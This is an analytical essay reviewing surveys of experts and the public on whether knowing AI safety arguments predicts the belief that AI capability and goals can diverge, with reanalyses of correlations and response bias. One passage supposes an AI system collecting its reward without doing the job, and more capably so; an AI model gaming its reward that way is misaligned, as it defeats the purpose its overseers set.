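Many of Field's questions probably had closer to 86 respondents than 111. Field reports that 66.3% of respondents were academics, 16.3% worked in industry, 9.3% were safety researchers and 8.1% did something else. These percentages match 57, 14, 8 and 7 people out of 86. They can't be shares of 111, because 73 academics would be 65.8% and 74 would be 66.7%. Field's breakdown of when each group wanted AGI built also fits groups of these sizes.

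This is an inference, and one of Field's charts lists 10 people in the safety group. But Field also says that 87 people reached the final third of the survey, which would explain the smaller number if the question about jobs came near the end. The averages in the safety researchers' column above all equal a whole number divided by 7, rounded to two decimal places (1.57 is 11 divided by 7, for example), so perhaps only seven of the eight rated the statements.

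The gap between 29% and 41% seems less impressive given how few people are involved. If 21% of 86 people knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, that is 18 people, and about five of them agreed with the tools statement. If they had agreed as often as everyone else, about seven would have, so the difference is roughly two people, or three if the sample was 111. The result for scalable oversight is harder to attribute to chance. About three of 20 people agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with the eight we would expect from the rate among the others.

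The correlation of -0.23 is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about -0.40 to -0.05 with 111 people, and from -0.42 to -0.02 with 86, so the true correlation could be anywhere from moderate to almost zero. At -0.23, familiarity and the belief that people overstate the risks share about 5% of their variance.

Field's chart of correlations between knowing each of three safety terms and holding each of five beliefs marks 11 of the 15 as statistically significant, which seems too many. With 111 people, a correlation normally has to be at least 0.19 in either direction to pass the 5% threshold, and only six of the 15 are that large. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and expecting self-preservation drives is only 0.17. Field may have counted people's answers before and after a reading exercise as separate observations, but even with double the sample, the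 smallest of the marked correlations would not be significant.

The self-ratings may also be inaccurate. Field's experts may judge their own knowledge better than the teachers in Taiwan did, but the survey included no invented terms to check for overclaiming and no questions about what the real terms meant.

### The effect of eight safety researchers

In Field's survey, the safety researchers were far more worried than the other respondents and probably knew the safety terms much better. That alone would make familiarity with the terms correlate with worry across the whole sample, even if knowing the terms made no difference to how worried people were among academics, among engineers or among safety researchers.

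Field's published averages are enough for a rough calculation. When one of two measures is simply whether a person belongs to a group, the correlation is:

r = (difference between the averages ÷ standard deviation) × √(p × (1 - p))

Safety researchers gave the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks an average rating of 1.57. The average across all 86 respondents was 3.13, with a standard deviation of 1.19. If 8 of the respondents (9.3%) were safety researchers, everyone else's average was about 3.29, and the correlation between being a safety researcher and agreeing with the statement is about -0.42.

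If familiarity and belief are uncorrelated within each group, their overall correlation is the correlation between familiarity and group membership multiplied by the correlation between group membership and belief. Field doesn't report the first of these, but if it were 0.55, the overall correlation would be 0.55 × -0.42, or -0.23, which is what Field observed.

An assumption of 0.55 is high but believable. Field scored familiarity from 0 to 4, and the published shares suggest a standard deviation of about 1.3. The safety researchers would then need to average roughly 3.5, with about half knowing instrumental convergence well and half knowing it fairly well. That is plausible for people who had been on an AI safety fellowship. If they averaged only 3, membership would still produce a correlation of about -0.18, most of the observed figure.

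The table shows the same calculation for the other beliefs in Field's chart. The first column of figures comes from Field. The other two are estimates, and the last is based on an assumed correlation of 0.55 between familiarity and being a safety researcher.

| Statement | Correlation with knowing instrumental convergence | Correlation with being a safety researcher | Correlation that membership alone would produce |
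|---|---|---|---|
| People overstate catastrophic risks | -0.23 | -0.42 | -0.23 |
| We can always turn AIs off | -0.30 | -0.36 | -0.20 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Future AIs will be tools | -0.19 | -0.15 | -0.08 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Being a safety researcher could explain the whole correlation with the belief that people overstate the risks. It could explain less than half of the correlations with the two statements closest to the divergence belief, because safety researchers differed less from everyone else on those statements. On self-preservation, they averaged 3.71 and academics 3.35 on a five-point scale, while the gap on whether people overstate the risks was 1.7 points.

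In this survey, safety researchers stood out more in how dangerous they thought AI was than in what they believed about its goals, even though much of their literature is about goals. Seven or eight people are too few to establish that this is true of safety researchers in general. But the result is a reason not to substitute a survey of risk beliefs for a survey about goals, because the two may divide experts differently.

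For both statements, membership leaves a correlation of about 0.11 or 0.12 in size unexplained. Knowing the arguments could have a small effect of its own on what researchers expect of AI's goals. Chance could also produce this, since a correlation among 86 people needs to be about 0.21 to pass the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Field could largely settle the matter by recalculating the correlations without the safety researchers. If familiarity still predicted the beliefs among academics and engineers, working in AI safety could not explain the link. Field reports average ratings for each job, but appears to have calculated the correlations for everyone together. Nobody seems to have replicated the survey with a larger sample or a test of knowledge.

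Familiarity with the safety arguments may still matter. The safety researchers may be worried because of what they have read, in which case excluding them from the analysis would hide a real effect of knowledge. They may equally have been worried first and then gone into safety research, and a single survey can't show which came first.

### Are there two camps?

Field interprets the answers as evidence of two worldviews among experts, "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". People who thought future AIs would be tools also tended to think that others overstate the risks and that we can always turn AIs off. People who expected AIs to have self-preservation drives tended to think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Preferences about timing also fitted this pattern, as people who wanted AGI soon rated the statement about turning AIs off 3.4 on average,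 compared with 1.8 among those who wanted AGI never to arrive, although the second group probably contained only six people.

These beliefs are correlated, but that doesn't show that experts fall into two camps. Height and weight are also correlated, yet most people are somewhere in the middle rather than tall and heavy or short and light. The average rating of the tools statement was 3.06, almost exactly neutral, and many respondents may have had no firm view. To show that there are two camps, Field would need to find that few people hold views in between.

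Field prefers to explain disagreement among experts by unfamiliarity with the safety arguments. That explanation would be attractive if experts fell into two camps and one had never encountered the arguments. But if most experts' views are spread between relaxed and alarmed, familiarity is one of many things that might shift a person's view slightly.

### The reading experiment

Field also tried to change people's minds. Partway through the survey, each participant read one of four texts, chosen at random, then rated the statements again:

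- Stuart Russell's *Myths and Moonshine*, the source of the argument about getting "exactly what you ask for" that Grace and colleagues put to researchers
- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning about technology that concentrates on fields other than AI
- Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes a vivid scenario for the near future
- a WIRED article by Will Knight on blocking malicious uses of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor existential risk and served as the control

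Participants found Russell's text the most convincing. After reading, they were slightly less inclined to say that people overstate catastrophic risks and slightly more inclined to say that researchers should be concerned. These changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and Field found no significant difference between the texts.

If sceptics were sceptical mainly because they hadn't encountered the arguments, reading one should have made some difference. Field interprets the small changes as a sign that experts have robust worldviews and may be defensive about them. That conflicts somewhat with the unfamiliarity explanation, since a defensive expert has encountered the argument and resisted it. Some of the objections Field quotes look like plain disagreement. One participant dismissed a text as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and others complained that a text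 naively extended trend lines into the future.

But the experiment was too small to support either interpretation. If the 87 people who continued past the reading were split evenly, about 22 read each text. If their ratings before and after the reading correlated at 0.8, which is plausible for the same question asked twice within minutes, a text would have had to shift ratings by about 0.6 of a point on the five-point scale to have an 80% chance of being distinguished from the control. That would be a large effect for an excerpt that takes less than five minutes to read. The experiment would usually have missed a shift of 0.2 of a point.

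Only Russell's text was chosen to summarise the case for worrying about alignment, so only about 22 people read the argument most relevant to AI's goals. Some of them must have known it already, since about half of Field's respondents said they knew the alignment problem well or fairly well.

### Researchers who had thought more about the risks

In a much larger 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. About 10% answered "a great deal". Those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median probability of 9% to human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, compared with 5% among those who had thought about it "little" or "very little".

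This fits Field's result, but the difference depended on the question. On the same survey's question about an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, the median probability was 5% in both groups. The people who had thought more gave a higher median probability to an extremely good outcome (15%, compared with 10%). So there is some evidence that people who had thought more had more extreme expectations in both directions, and less evidence that they were more pessimistic.

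Grace and colleagues also report a much larger difference, which is probably an error. According to one of their tables, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. But if the median in the first group was 5%, at most half of its members can have given more than 10%. The same figures appear in the 2024 preprint, so the mistake, whichever table it is in, was not corrected before publication.

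People can think a lot about a subject without knowing its literature. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* used a more direct question about how much people had heard or read of the arguments, but it also relied on their own ratings. Grace and colleagues add that people may think more about AI because they are already worried, so it is unclear which causes the other.

In their data, more experienced researchers were less worried, whereas they should have been among the most worried if working on AI for a long time led people to the same conclusions as thinking about its risks. Of all respondents, 57.8% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 54.4% of those who had spent at least five years in their field, 51.4% after ten years and 48.0% after twenty. Among people whose work had been cited at least 10,000 times, it was 56.3%. Years and citations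 are rough measures of technical knowledge, but the small differences by seniority, like Field's technical ratings, are evidence against the idea that technical expertise by itself makes researchers more alarmed.

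## Does tested knowledge predict these beliefs among the public?

No published study appears to have properly tested people's knowledge of how AI works and also asked whether they believe AI capability and goals can diverge. Myers and Everett came closest, but their quiz only covered recognising AI in everyday products, and it didn't predict people's answers. *Are the robots taking over?* (2024) proposes, as a theory rather than a finding, that people's knowledge of AI shapes how they see it. It lists misalignment with human values among their common worries.

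Researchers who tested people's knowledge have mostly asked how worried they were about AI, which at best reflects a belief about risk, or how willing they were to use it. People with higher scores tended to be slightly less worried and, for many tasks, less willing to use AI. Someone could hold either attitude regardless of what they believed about AI's goals.

Studies in which people only rated their own AI literacy, such as *A double-edged impact of AI literacy on consumers' willingness*, provide little evidence on whether tested knowledge predicts these beliefs.

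### Pew's six questions

*Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023) has the largest sample. In December 2022, 11,004 US adults answered six multiple-choice questions about where people encounter AI. In one, the correct answer was a fitness tracker that analyses exercise and sleep, and the wrong answers included a thermometer. Among respondents, 30% got all six right and 31% got two or fewer.

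Among people who answered every quiz question correctly, 31% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 21% were more excited than concerned. Among those with two or fewer right answers, 42% were more concerned and 12% were more excited. If we count concern as 1, excitement as -1 and an equal mixture as 0, the correlation with quiz score (grouped as low, medium or high) is about -0.11, which means the two measures share just over 1% of their variance.

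Education or income, rather than knowledge of AI, may explain even this small link. Among people with a postgraduate degree, 53% got full marks, compared with 14% of those with no education beyond high school, and the gap between rich and poor was almost as large. Kennedy and colleagues did not adjust the levels of concern they published for education or income, either of which could make someone more relaxed about new technology.

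The quiz may also partly measure confidence. Each question had a "not sure" option, which counted as a wrong answer, and women chose it more often than men. Someone who guesses boldly will get some questions right by luck and may also be bolder about AI.

The outcome was general worry, which doesn't measure any of the claims from (a) to (d).

Concern has since grown by more than the gap between low and high scorers. The Pew Research Center found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, up from 38% in December 2022. Americans have presumably learned something about AI since ChatGPT appeared. If knowledge alone calmed people, we would expect concern to have fallen, unless something else frightened them more.

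### Fear of AI and willingness to use it

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) used two harder tests. One had 25 questions on where companies use AI, how it works, how to use it well and what regulations require. The other had 17 questions, which Claude and ChatGPT-4 wrote to cover a published list of AI competencies.

Their Study 5 is the only one of the set with a measure of risk beliefs in its main results. 1,000 people recruited through Prolific took the 17-question test and rated how far they feared that AI would:

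- make us lose our humanity
- turn against humans
- make humans obsolete
- make humans lose the ability to connect with each other

Each extra correct answer was associated with an average fear rating 0.09 points lower on a seven-point scale, so someone with 15 right answers would, on average, rate their fear less than half a point lower than someone with 10. The correlation was about -0.11, the same as in the Pew data.

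Only the fear that AI will turn against humans is clearly about an AI's goals, and Tully and colleagues averaged it with the other three fears.

The true correlation with fear could be somewhat larger than -0.11, because the test was probably not very reliable. The Kuder-Richardson formula 21 gives a cautious estimate of a test's reliability from its number of questions (k), the average score (M) and the standard deviation (s):

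reliability ≈ k/(k - 1) × (1 - M(k - M)/(k × s²))

The test has 17 questions, with an average score of 12.55 and a standard deviation of 2.28, which gives an estimated reliability of about 0.4. The true reliability is probably higher, because the formula underestimates it when some questions are harder than others. Correcting for unreliability in both the test and the fear ratings would give a correlation between about -0.12, if the test were perfectly reliable, and -0.19, if its reliability were 0.4.

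But general knowledge could account for the whole link between AI knowledge and fear. In Study 3, 401 people took tests of AI knowledge and of general knowledge (history, biology, geography and literature), and the two scores had a correlation of 0.51. If general knowledge had a correlation of -0.22 with fear, it would produce a correlation of 0.51 × -0.22, or -0.11, between AI knowledge and fear, even if knowing about AI made no difference. Study 5 didn't test general knowledge, so nobody can check this with its data.

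Most of the paper is about willingness to use AI. The table gives the correlation between test scores and each outcome, with the Pew data for comparison. Tully and colleagues report regression results, which the table converts to correlations by dividing each t statistic by √(t² + degrees of freedom). A negative correlation means that people who knew more were less worried or less willing.

| Study | People tested | Questions | Outcome | Type of outcome | Correlation (r) |
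|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and colleagues | 11,004 US adults | 6 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | General worry | -0.11 |
| Tully and colleagues, Study 5 | 1,000 people on Prolific | 17 | Fears about AI's effect on humanity | Risk belief | -0.11 |
| Study 5, same people | 1,000 people on Prolific | 17 | Readiness to adopt AI | Willingness to use | -0.07 |
| Study 2 | 234 undergraduates | 25 | Would use a chatbot for written assignments | Willingness to use | -0.23 |
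| Study 3 | 401 people on Mechanical Turk | 17 | Used AI tools in the last six months | Reported use | -0.28 |
| Study 4 | 1,006 US adults | 25 | Prefers AI to a human for five tasks | Willingness to use | -0.32 |
| Study 6 | 1,099 people on Mechanical Turk | 25 | Prefers AI to a human for 26 tasks | Willingness to use | -0.19 |

The link with use is fairly robust. In Study 3 it held after controlling for general knowledge, gender, desire for independence and readiness to adopt new technology, and elsewhere it held after controlling for demographics. The link would surprise most people. When Tully and colleagues asked 36 executives at an insurance company which customers they would target with new AI products, all 36 chose those who knew more about AI.

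Willingness to use AI is a poor measure of beliefs about its risks. In Study 5, people who scored higher on the knowledge test feared AI less and thought it more capable, yet were slightly less willing to use it. When Tully and colleagues controlled for fear and perceived capability, the link between knowledge and reluctance got stronger. Anyone who treated reluctance as a sign of fear would have wrongly concluded that more knowledgeable people feared AI more.

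Tully and colleagues attribute the reluctance to AI seeming less magical to people who know more about it. Lower scorers agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry" and felt more awe when they thought about AI. The results of Study 7, which had 1,006 participants, fit this explanation. People who knew less were keener on AI for tasks that seemed to need human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial, while people who knew more were keener on it for tasks that didn't, such as checking facts for a news outlet.

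A follow-up to Study 6 comes closer to AI's values. Participants were asked about the ethics of having AI do each of the 26 tasks, which included hiring and firing employees and recommending a romantic partner. People with lower scores thought these uses of AI less ethical than people with higher scores did. This is weak evidence against a link between knowledge and the divergence belief, because someone can think it ethical to let software choose their music without believing that the software has good motives.

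Tully and colleagues also compared 27 countries and found less enthusiasm for AI in those with more AI talent, as measured by job titles, courses and programming activity. The correlation was about -0.60, much stronger than the correlations for individuals. But countries differ in many other ways, and adjusting for human development reduced the estimated effect by 40%. The comparison also doesn't show that the AI specialists in those countries were the unenthusiastic ones.

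Study 5 was large enough to detect a correlation as small as about 0.1 between tested knowledge and the divergence belief. It lacked only a question to measure that belief, such as whether a more capable AI would care more about avoiding harm.

### Medical AI, and people who study AI

Said, Potinteu and colleagues (2023), in *An artificial intelligence perspective*, examined how knowledge and confidence shape people's views of AI's risks and benefits. Said, Schumacher and Huff, in *The Influence of Medical and AI Knowledge on Risk and Benefit Perceptions*, report that in earlier research, people who knew more about AI saw less risk in it, even when its risks and benefits were balanced.

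They then studied medical AI with 750 participants: 544 laypeople, 66 medical experts, 11 AI experts and 129 current or former AI students. People who knew more about AI saw lower risks and higher benefits, and so did people who rated their own knowledge highly. The abstract gives the direction of these links but not their size.

The AI experts saw smaller benefits than the students and laypeople did, though 11 experts are too few to draw firm conclusions from. People with medical expertise saw higher risks. A doctor may know nothing about training a model but a great deal about what happens when someone misreads a scan, so the effect of knowledge may depend on whether it is about the tool or about what can go wrong.

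All of this is about risk in a narrow sense, such as a wrong diagnosis, and not about AI's goals.

Some researchers have compared people with and without AI training instead of testing their knowledge. According to *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), 119 academic AI experts saw lower risks in AI than 1,110 members of the public did. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) reports mixed results from 139 students. Those specialising in AI were more concerned than other students when the questionnaire named a risk, such as biased decisions or autonomous weapons. But they gave lower risk ratings than other students did to realistic applications described without mentioning a risk, and were more willing to adopt them.

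The paper interprets this as "risk underappreciation", meaning that the AI students failed to recognise dangers in practice. That may be so, but a rating of how risky an application seems has no right answer, and the AI students may have noticed the same dangers and thought them manageable. The result does show that people with AI training can look more or less worried than others depending on how a question is worded.

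### Programming experience before ChatGPT

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's 2018 survey of 2,000 US adults allows a comparison between having a technical degree and having technical experience. Their chapter *High-level machine intelligence* covers machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than a typical human. Among respondents, 31% supported developing such machines and 27% opposed it.

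After Zhang and Dafoe adjusted for age, sex, education, income, politics and religion, people with experience of computer science or programming were 0.36 of a standard deviation more supportive. A degree in computer science or engineering added almost nothing. Support for AI in general followed the same pattern, with figures of 0.30 for experience and 0.05 for a degree. Many graduates also had experience, so the 0.05 compares people with and without a degree who were otherwise alike. The degree category was also broad and could include civil engineers who had never written a program.

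Support for a technology isn't a belief about its goals, and Zhang and Dafoe's other questions tell us little more about such beliefs. In their survey, 34% of Americans expected high-level machine intelligence to harm humanity in the long run, including 12% who chose "extremely bad", which could mean extinction. More than a quarter expected its effect to be good. The chapter doesn't compare the answers of people with and without a computing background.

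Expected outcomes correlated with support for AI at 0.69, so programmers probably expected better outcomes than other people did. They may also have supported AI because they found it interesting or hoped to earn a living from it.

The 195 people with a computing or engineering degree gave, on average, a 69% chance that such machines would arrive by 2068, compared with 81% among everyone else. Their greater doubt could make them less worried about AI without changing their view of what goals a superintelligence would have.

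Zhang and Dafoe also asked respondents how important it was to deal with 13 problems raised by AI, including value alignment. Value alignment scored 2.55 on a scale from 0 to 3, in the middle of the 13 scores, which ranged from 2.47 to 2.62. Respondents seem to have thought nearly everything on the list was important, so the ratings are weak evidence of how they saw AI's values in particular.

### How knowledge could push people in opposite directions

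Learning about AI could change someone's beliefs in several ways at once, and some of the effects might cancel out.

The loss of magic that Tully and colleagues describe could make the divergence belief more common. People who know that a program can predict which jokes others will laugh at, without finding anything funny, may more easily see that a program can write a kind message without being kind. This is close to the distinction between moral competence and moral motivation. But Tully and colleagues' main studies measured magic and awe, not whether people credited AI with feelings, so the link to the divergence belief is speculative. People who no longer find AI magical may also conclude that it is a mere tool with no goals to worry about.

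Knowledge can also make people more aware of AI's failures. *The anatomy of AI implementation skepticism in Polish healthcare* reports that health workers' self-rated AI knowledge was almost unrelated to the obstacles they saw to using AI. In interviews, though, one hospital manager said, "The more we know, the more critically we approach AI", and some participants described becoming more alert to errors and legal liability as they learned.

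Which failures people learn about affects what they believe about AI's goals. A more capable system might catch a tumour that a weaker one missed. But when a system has found a way to collect its reward without doing the job, a more capable one might be even better at cheating. Someone who knows only about failures like the missed tumour has no reason to doubt that greater capability will fix everything.

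The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM), a German research institute where some of Said's co-authors work, suggests on its project page *Psychological determinants of risk perception about Artificial Intelligence* that uncertainty may make laypeople wary, while experts may believe they can control the risks or may want to play them down. Either tendency in experts would reduce their risk beliefs without changing the divergence belief. Many of the machine-learning researchers Gates interviewed similarly thought the risks could be controlled, because they trusted designers and testing to catch a bad objective.

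That confidence may be misplaced. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from AI. Those who rated their AI literacy highly were more confident and less accurate in judging how well they had done. The study used self-ratings rather than tests of knowledge, but when a study tests knowledge and doesn't measure confidence, researchers can easily mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other.

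Finally, people who take an interest in AI may come across the safety arguments, which could strengthen both the divergence belief and the risk belief. But that exposure is far from guaranteed. Someone who can explain what training data is may well never have encountered the idea that intelligence and goals can vary independently.

Because of these opposing effects, we can't work out how knowledge relates to the divergence belief from how it relates to fear. If two measures have correlations of a and b with a third, the correlation between them can be anything in this range:

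a × b ± √((1 - a²) × (1 - b²))

Tully and colleagues found a correlation of -0.11 between knowledge and fear of AI. If people who hold the divergence belief were much more afraid of AI than others, with a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between knowledge and the divergence belief could be anywhere from about -0.92 to 0.81. We therefore can't determine from the data on fear whether that correlation is positive or negative, although nobody expects it to be near either end of the range.

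### Knowledge of science in general

Researchers have studied the link between knowledge and attitudes for far longer in other areas of science. A popular early idea was the knowledge deficit model. *Acceptance and Readiness for AI Among United Arab Emirates–Based Health Care Practitioners* describes it as the view that people who know more about a technology judge its risks and benefits more accurately. The paper uses the model but acknowledges that it is heavily criticised.

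One reason for the criticism is that the link is weak. In 2008, Nick Allum and others combined 193 national surveys from 40 countries. People who knew more scientific facts tended to have more favourable attitudes to science, but the average correlation was below 0.1. The correlation varied little between countries and more between areas of science.

The link is probably weak for AI too. The correlations of -0.11 with worry and fear are about what this research would lead us to expect, and it would be surprising if a general AI quiz predicted the divergence belief much better. A test that covered how developers choose rewards, and what goes wrong when they choose badly, might predict it better because those topics are closer to the subject of the belief.

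Another reason to doubt the deficit model is that knowledge sometimes increases disagreement. In 2012, Dan Kahan and others reported that Americans with more scientific knowledge and better numerical skills were, on average, very slightly less concerned about climate change. However, people who knew more were a little more concerned if they held egalitarian values, and less concerned if they favoured hierarchy and individualism. Kahan's explanation is that people use their knowledge to defend their group's position.

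Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff found a similar pattern in 2017 for several subjects that divide Americans by politics or religion, including evolution and stem cell research. They found little sign of it for nanotechnology or genetically modified food. Disagreement seems to widen with knowledge mainly when people already associate each answer with a political or religious side.

In the available surveys, AI looks more like nanotechnology than climate change. Kennedy and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the parties in quiz scores, with 28% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats getting full marks. Wen and Chen surveyed 502 people in Taiwan and concluded that knowledge and science news mattered more than political ideology for how people saw the benefits of narrow AI (systems built for particular tasks). They expected ideology to matter more as AI use spread. Politics is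 already relevant, though, since *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* links conservative views to dislike of AI in high-stakes roles.

But the loyalties that matter may be to camps in the AI debate rather than to political parties. Someone who follows AI closely may feel closer to enthusiasts who want faster progress or to people who want to stop it, and may use what they learn to defend that camp's view of whether a superintelligence would be kind.

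Climate scientists broadly agree that humans are warming the planet, so we can say which of Kahan's well-informed groups was moving away from the evidence. No similar agreement exists about whether greater capability improves an AI's values. If well-informed people disagree about that, some may be defending their side, but others may have weighed uncertain evidence differently.

This possibility also means that a correlation of zero wouldn't show that knowledge makes no difference. Suppose that knowledge has a correlation of 0.2 with the divergence belief among 500 people who distrust technology companies, and of -0.2 among 500 who trust them. If the groups are otherwise alike, the overall correlation will be about zero. Myers and Everett's quiz result could mask a split like this.

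## Could selection or employment explain the pattern?

Researchers who say they know the safety literature tend to worry more about AI than those who don't, and members of the public who score well on AI quizzes tend to worry slightly less. Both links are weak, and knowledge may not cause either. Worried people may be more likely to answer surveys about AI, and to go into safety research and learn its vocabulary there. Employers may also influence what people believe or are willing to say.

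### Who answers

In a hypothetical group of 4,000 researchers, half know the safety arguments and half hold the divergence belief. The two are unrelated, so each of the four combinations has 1,000 people. The table shows what two surveys would find if some groups replied more often than others.

| Group | Replies if informed believers are keenest | Replies if only the indifferent stay away |
|---|---|---|
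| Know the arguments and hold the belief | 200 (20%) | 150 (15%) |
| Know the arguments only | 50 (5%) | 120 (12%) |
| Hold the belief only | 50 (5%) | 120 (12%) |
| Neither | 50 (5%) | 30 (3%) |
| **Believers among respondents who know the arguments** | 80% | 56% |
| **Believers among other respondents** | 50% | 80% |

Knowledge seems to correlate positively with the belief in one survey (r = 0.30) and negatively in the other (r = -0.24), but the correlation in the whole population is zero.

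Both surveys have a response rate of about 10%, but the low rate isn't what causes the trouble. If 10% of every group had replied, the results would be right apart from chance. The distortion depends on how the four response rates compare:

distortion = (rate for both × rate for neither) ÷ (rate for knowledge only × rate for belief only)

This is the factor by which uneven response rates multiply the odds ratio (the odds that a knowledgeable person holds the belief, divided by the odds that anyone else does). It is 4 in the first survey and about 0.3 in the second. When it equals 1, the link between knowledge and belief is undistorted, even if believers are over-represented. Suppose holding the belief doubles a person's chance of replying, from 10% to 20% among the knowledgeable and from 5% to 10% among the rest. If 50% of each group holds the belief, then 67% of the respondents in each group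 will hold it.

A survey can misestimate how common a belief is and still correctly show whether knowledge predicts it. The reverse can also happen, which matters for the best-known argument about who answers surveys of AI researchers.

### The dispute over the AI Impacts surveys

Several researchers objected to an AI survey after its median estimate of a 5% chance of human extinction or something similar made headlines. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports their complaints about the survey's questions and its respondents.

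Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey questions and declined to take part. He said that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he objected to being asked to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at everything. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it, because the survey included questions about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation, as she generally does when strangers email her requests for extra work. She suspected that junior people were more likely to reply, and pointed out that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

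Critics also noted that AI Impacts has received funding from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity's survival. Katja Grace replied that opinion within AI Impacts is more varied than people think, and that she had written a detailed case against the view that AI will drive humanity extinct. Funding seems more likely to have influenced which questions the survey included than how the 2,778 respondents answered them.

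Dietterich's objection to assuming that such machines will exist is fair, but it applies to only some of the results. Someone who gives the machines a 10% chance of ever existing, and a 5% chance of causing catastrophe if they do, puts the overall risk at 0.5%. But the three questions directly about extinction didn't include the assumption, and their medians were also 5% or 10%.

Mitchell was partly right about who responds. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited. But this made little difference to the results, since 59.0% of the highly cited respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 57.8% of all respondents. People in Asia were also less likely to respond, and those who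 had studied there gave higher probabilities of extinction, so underrepresenting them would have lowered the survey's estimates of that risk.

The main defence is that people had little opportunity to choose whether to respond based on their views. The invitation was vague, and the $50 payment gave people with no interest in AI risk a reason to take part. Of those who answered any questions, 95% reached the end. AI Impacts adds in its FAQ that only about 15% of people who opened the survey left without answering, and that extinction first came up on the third page.

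That 15% was 492 people. If all of them, like Dietterich, would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, the share giving at least 5% would fall from 57.8% to about 49%, and the median would drop to just below 5%. This assumption is very pessimistic, because many of them probably just ran out of time or interest.

People could also have refused without opening the survey. In 2024, AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they weren't taking part. Only 12 people used it, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research. AI Impacts says this suggests that something like 10% of non-respondents could have declined because of their opinions, but thinks that unlikely. Even if 10% did, and all of them would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, about 53% of researchers would still put it at 5% or more, assuming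 the other non-respondents resembled the respondents.

AI Impacts concedes that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to respond to its survey, and a few of them wrote to check that their colleagues had been invited. But only about 10% of respondents had thought a great deal about the social impacts of advanced AI, and the median answer was still 5% among those who had thought little about them. This convincingly defends the 5% figure, at least as a summary of what researchers would answer.

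Differences in who replies to a survey can make knowledge appear to predict belief, even when they barely change the overall result. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 researchers know the safety arguments, and that half of all researchers hold the divergence belief, whether or not they know the arguments. Everyone replies at a rate of 15%, except the 500 who both know the arguments and hold the belief, who reply at 30%. Among respondents, 52% will hold the belief instead of 50%, an error too small to notice. But the share will be 67% among respondents who know the arguments and 50% among those who don't.

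The higher extinction estimates from respondents who had thought a lot about the subject could partly reflect which of those people chose to reply. The check used for the headline figure can't correct for this, because it leaves out the people who have thought most about the subject, and researchers need them to study the effect of knowledge.

Field's survey is more exposed to this problem because its consent form told people that they would rate their familiarity with AI safety concepts and read about a threat from AI. Among researchers who had read about instrumental convergence, those who found it alarming may have been more willing to continue than those who did not. Field acknowledges that people interested in safety may have been more likely to respond, and suggests that splitting the sample by occupation reduces the bias. That works only if, within each occupation, people's beliefs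 did not affect whether they replied.

AI Impacts suggests measuring the remaining bias by paying some people much more than $50 and seeing whether their answers differ. A larger payment should bring in people who would otherwise not have responded. If the link between knowledge and belief stayed the same as the response rate rose, differences in who responds would be a less likely explanation for it.

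### Who goes into safety research

Even if everyone answered, career choice could create a link between knowledge and belief. Suppose that half of 10,000 computing graduates hold the divergence belief before reading any safety literature. If 4% of the believers and 0.5% of the others go into safety research, the field will have 225 members, of whom 200 (89%) hold the belief. All 225 then spend years learning terms such as "scalable oversight". In a survey, the large majority of people who know these terms will hold the belief, although nobody has changed their mind.

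This link is real, unlike one caused by uneven replies. Knowledge would predict the belief, in that you could guess a person's view more accurately if you knew what they had read. But teaching the vocabulary to the other 9,775 graduates might not change what they believe.

In a well-known example from philosophy, David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in 2009 through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work. About 15% accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with about 72% of specialists in the philosophy of religion.

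These specialists know the arguments for and against God's existence better than almost anyone. If that knowledge explained the gap, other philosophers would have strong grounds to reconsider their atheism. The more common explanation is that religious people are more likely to choose the subject, while atheists who think the arguments for God are hopeless have little reason to spend a career on them. Helen De Cruz later surveyed philosophers of religion about their motives, and many said their religious commitment came before their philosophical work. Some had since changed their minds, but not all in the same direction.

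Safety research could work the same way. A person who fears that AI will have terrible goals has a reason to work on the problem, and a person who thinks the fear is silly would probably rather build something. Safety researchers' agreement with each other is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the people who disagreed may have chosen other work. This doesn't show that the researchers are wrong, just as De Cruz's findings don't show that God doesn't exist.

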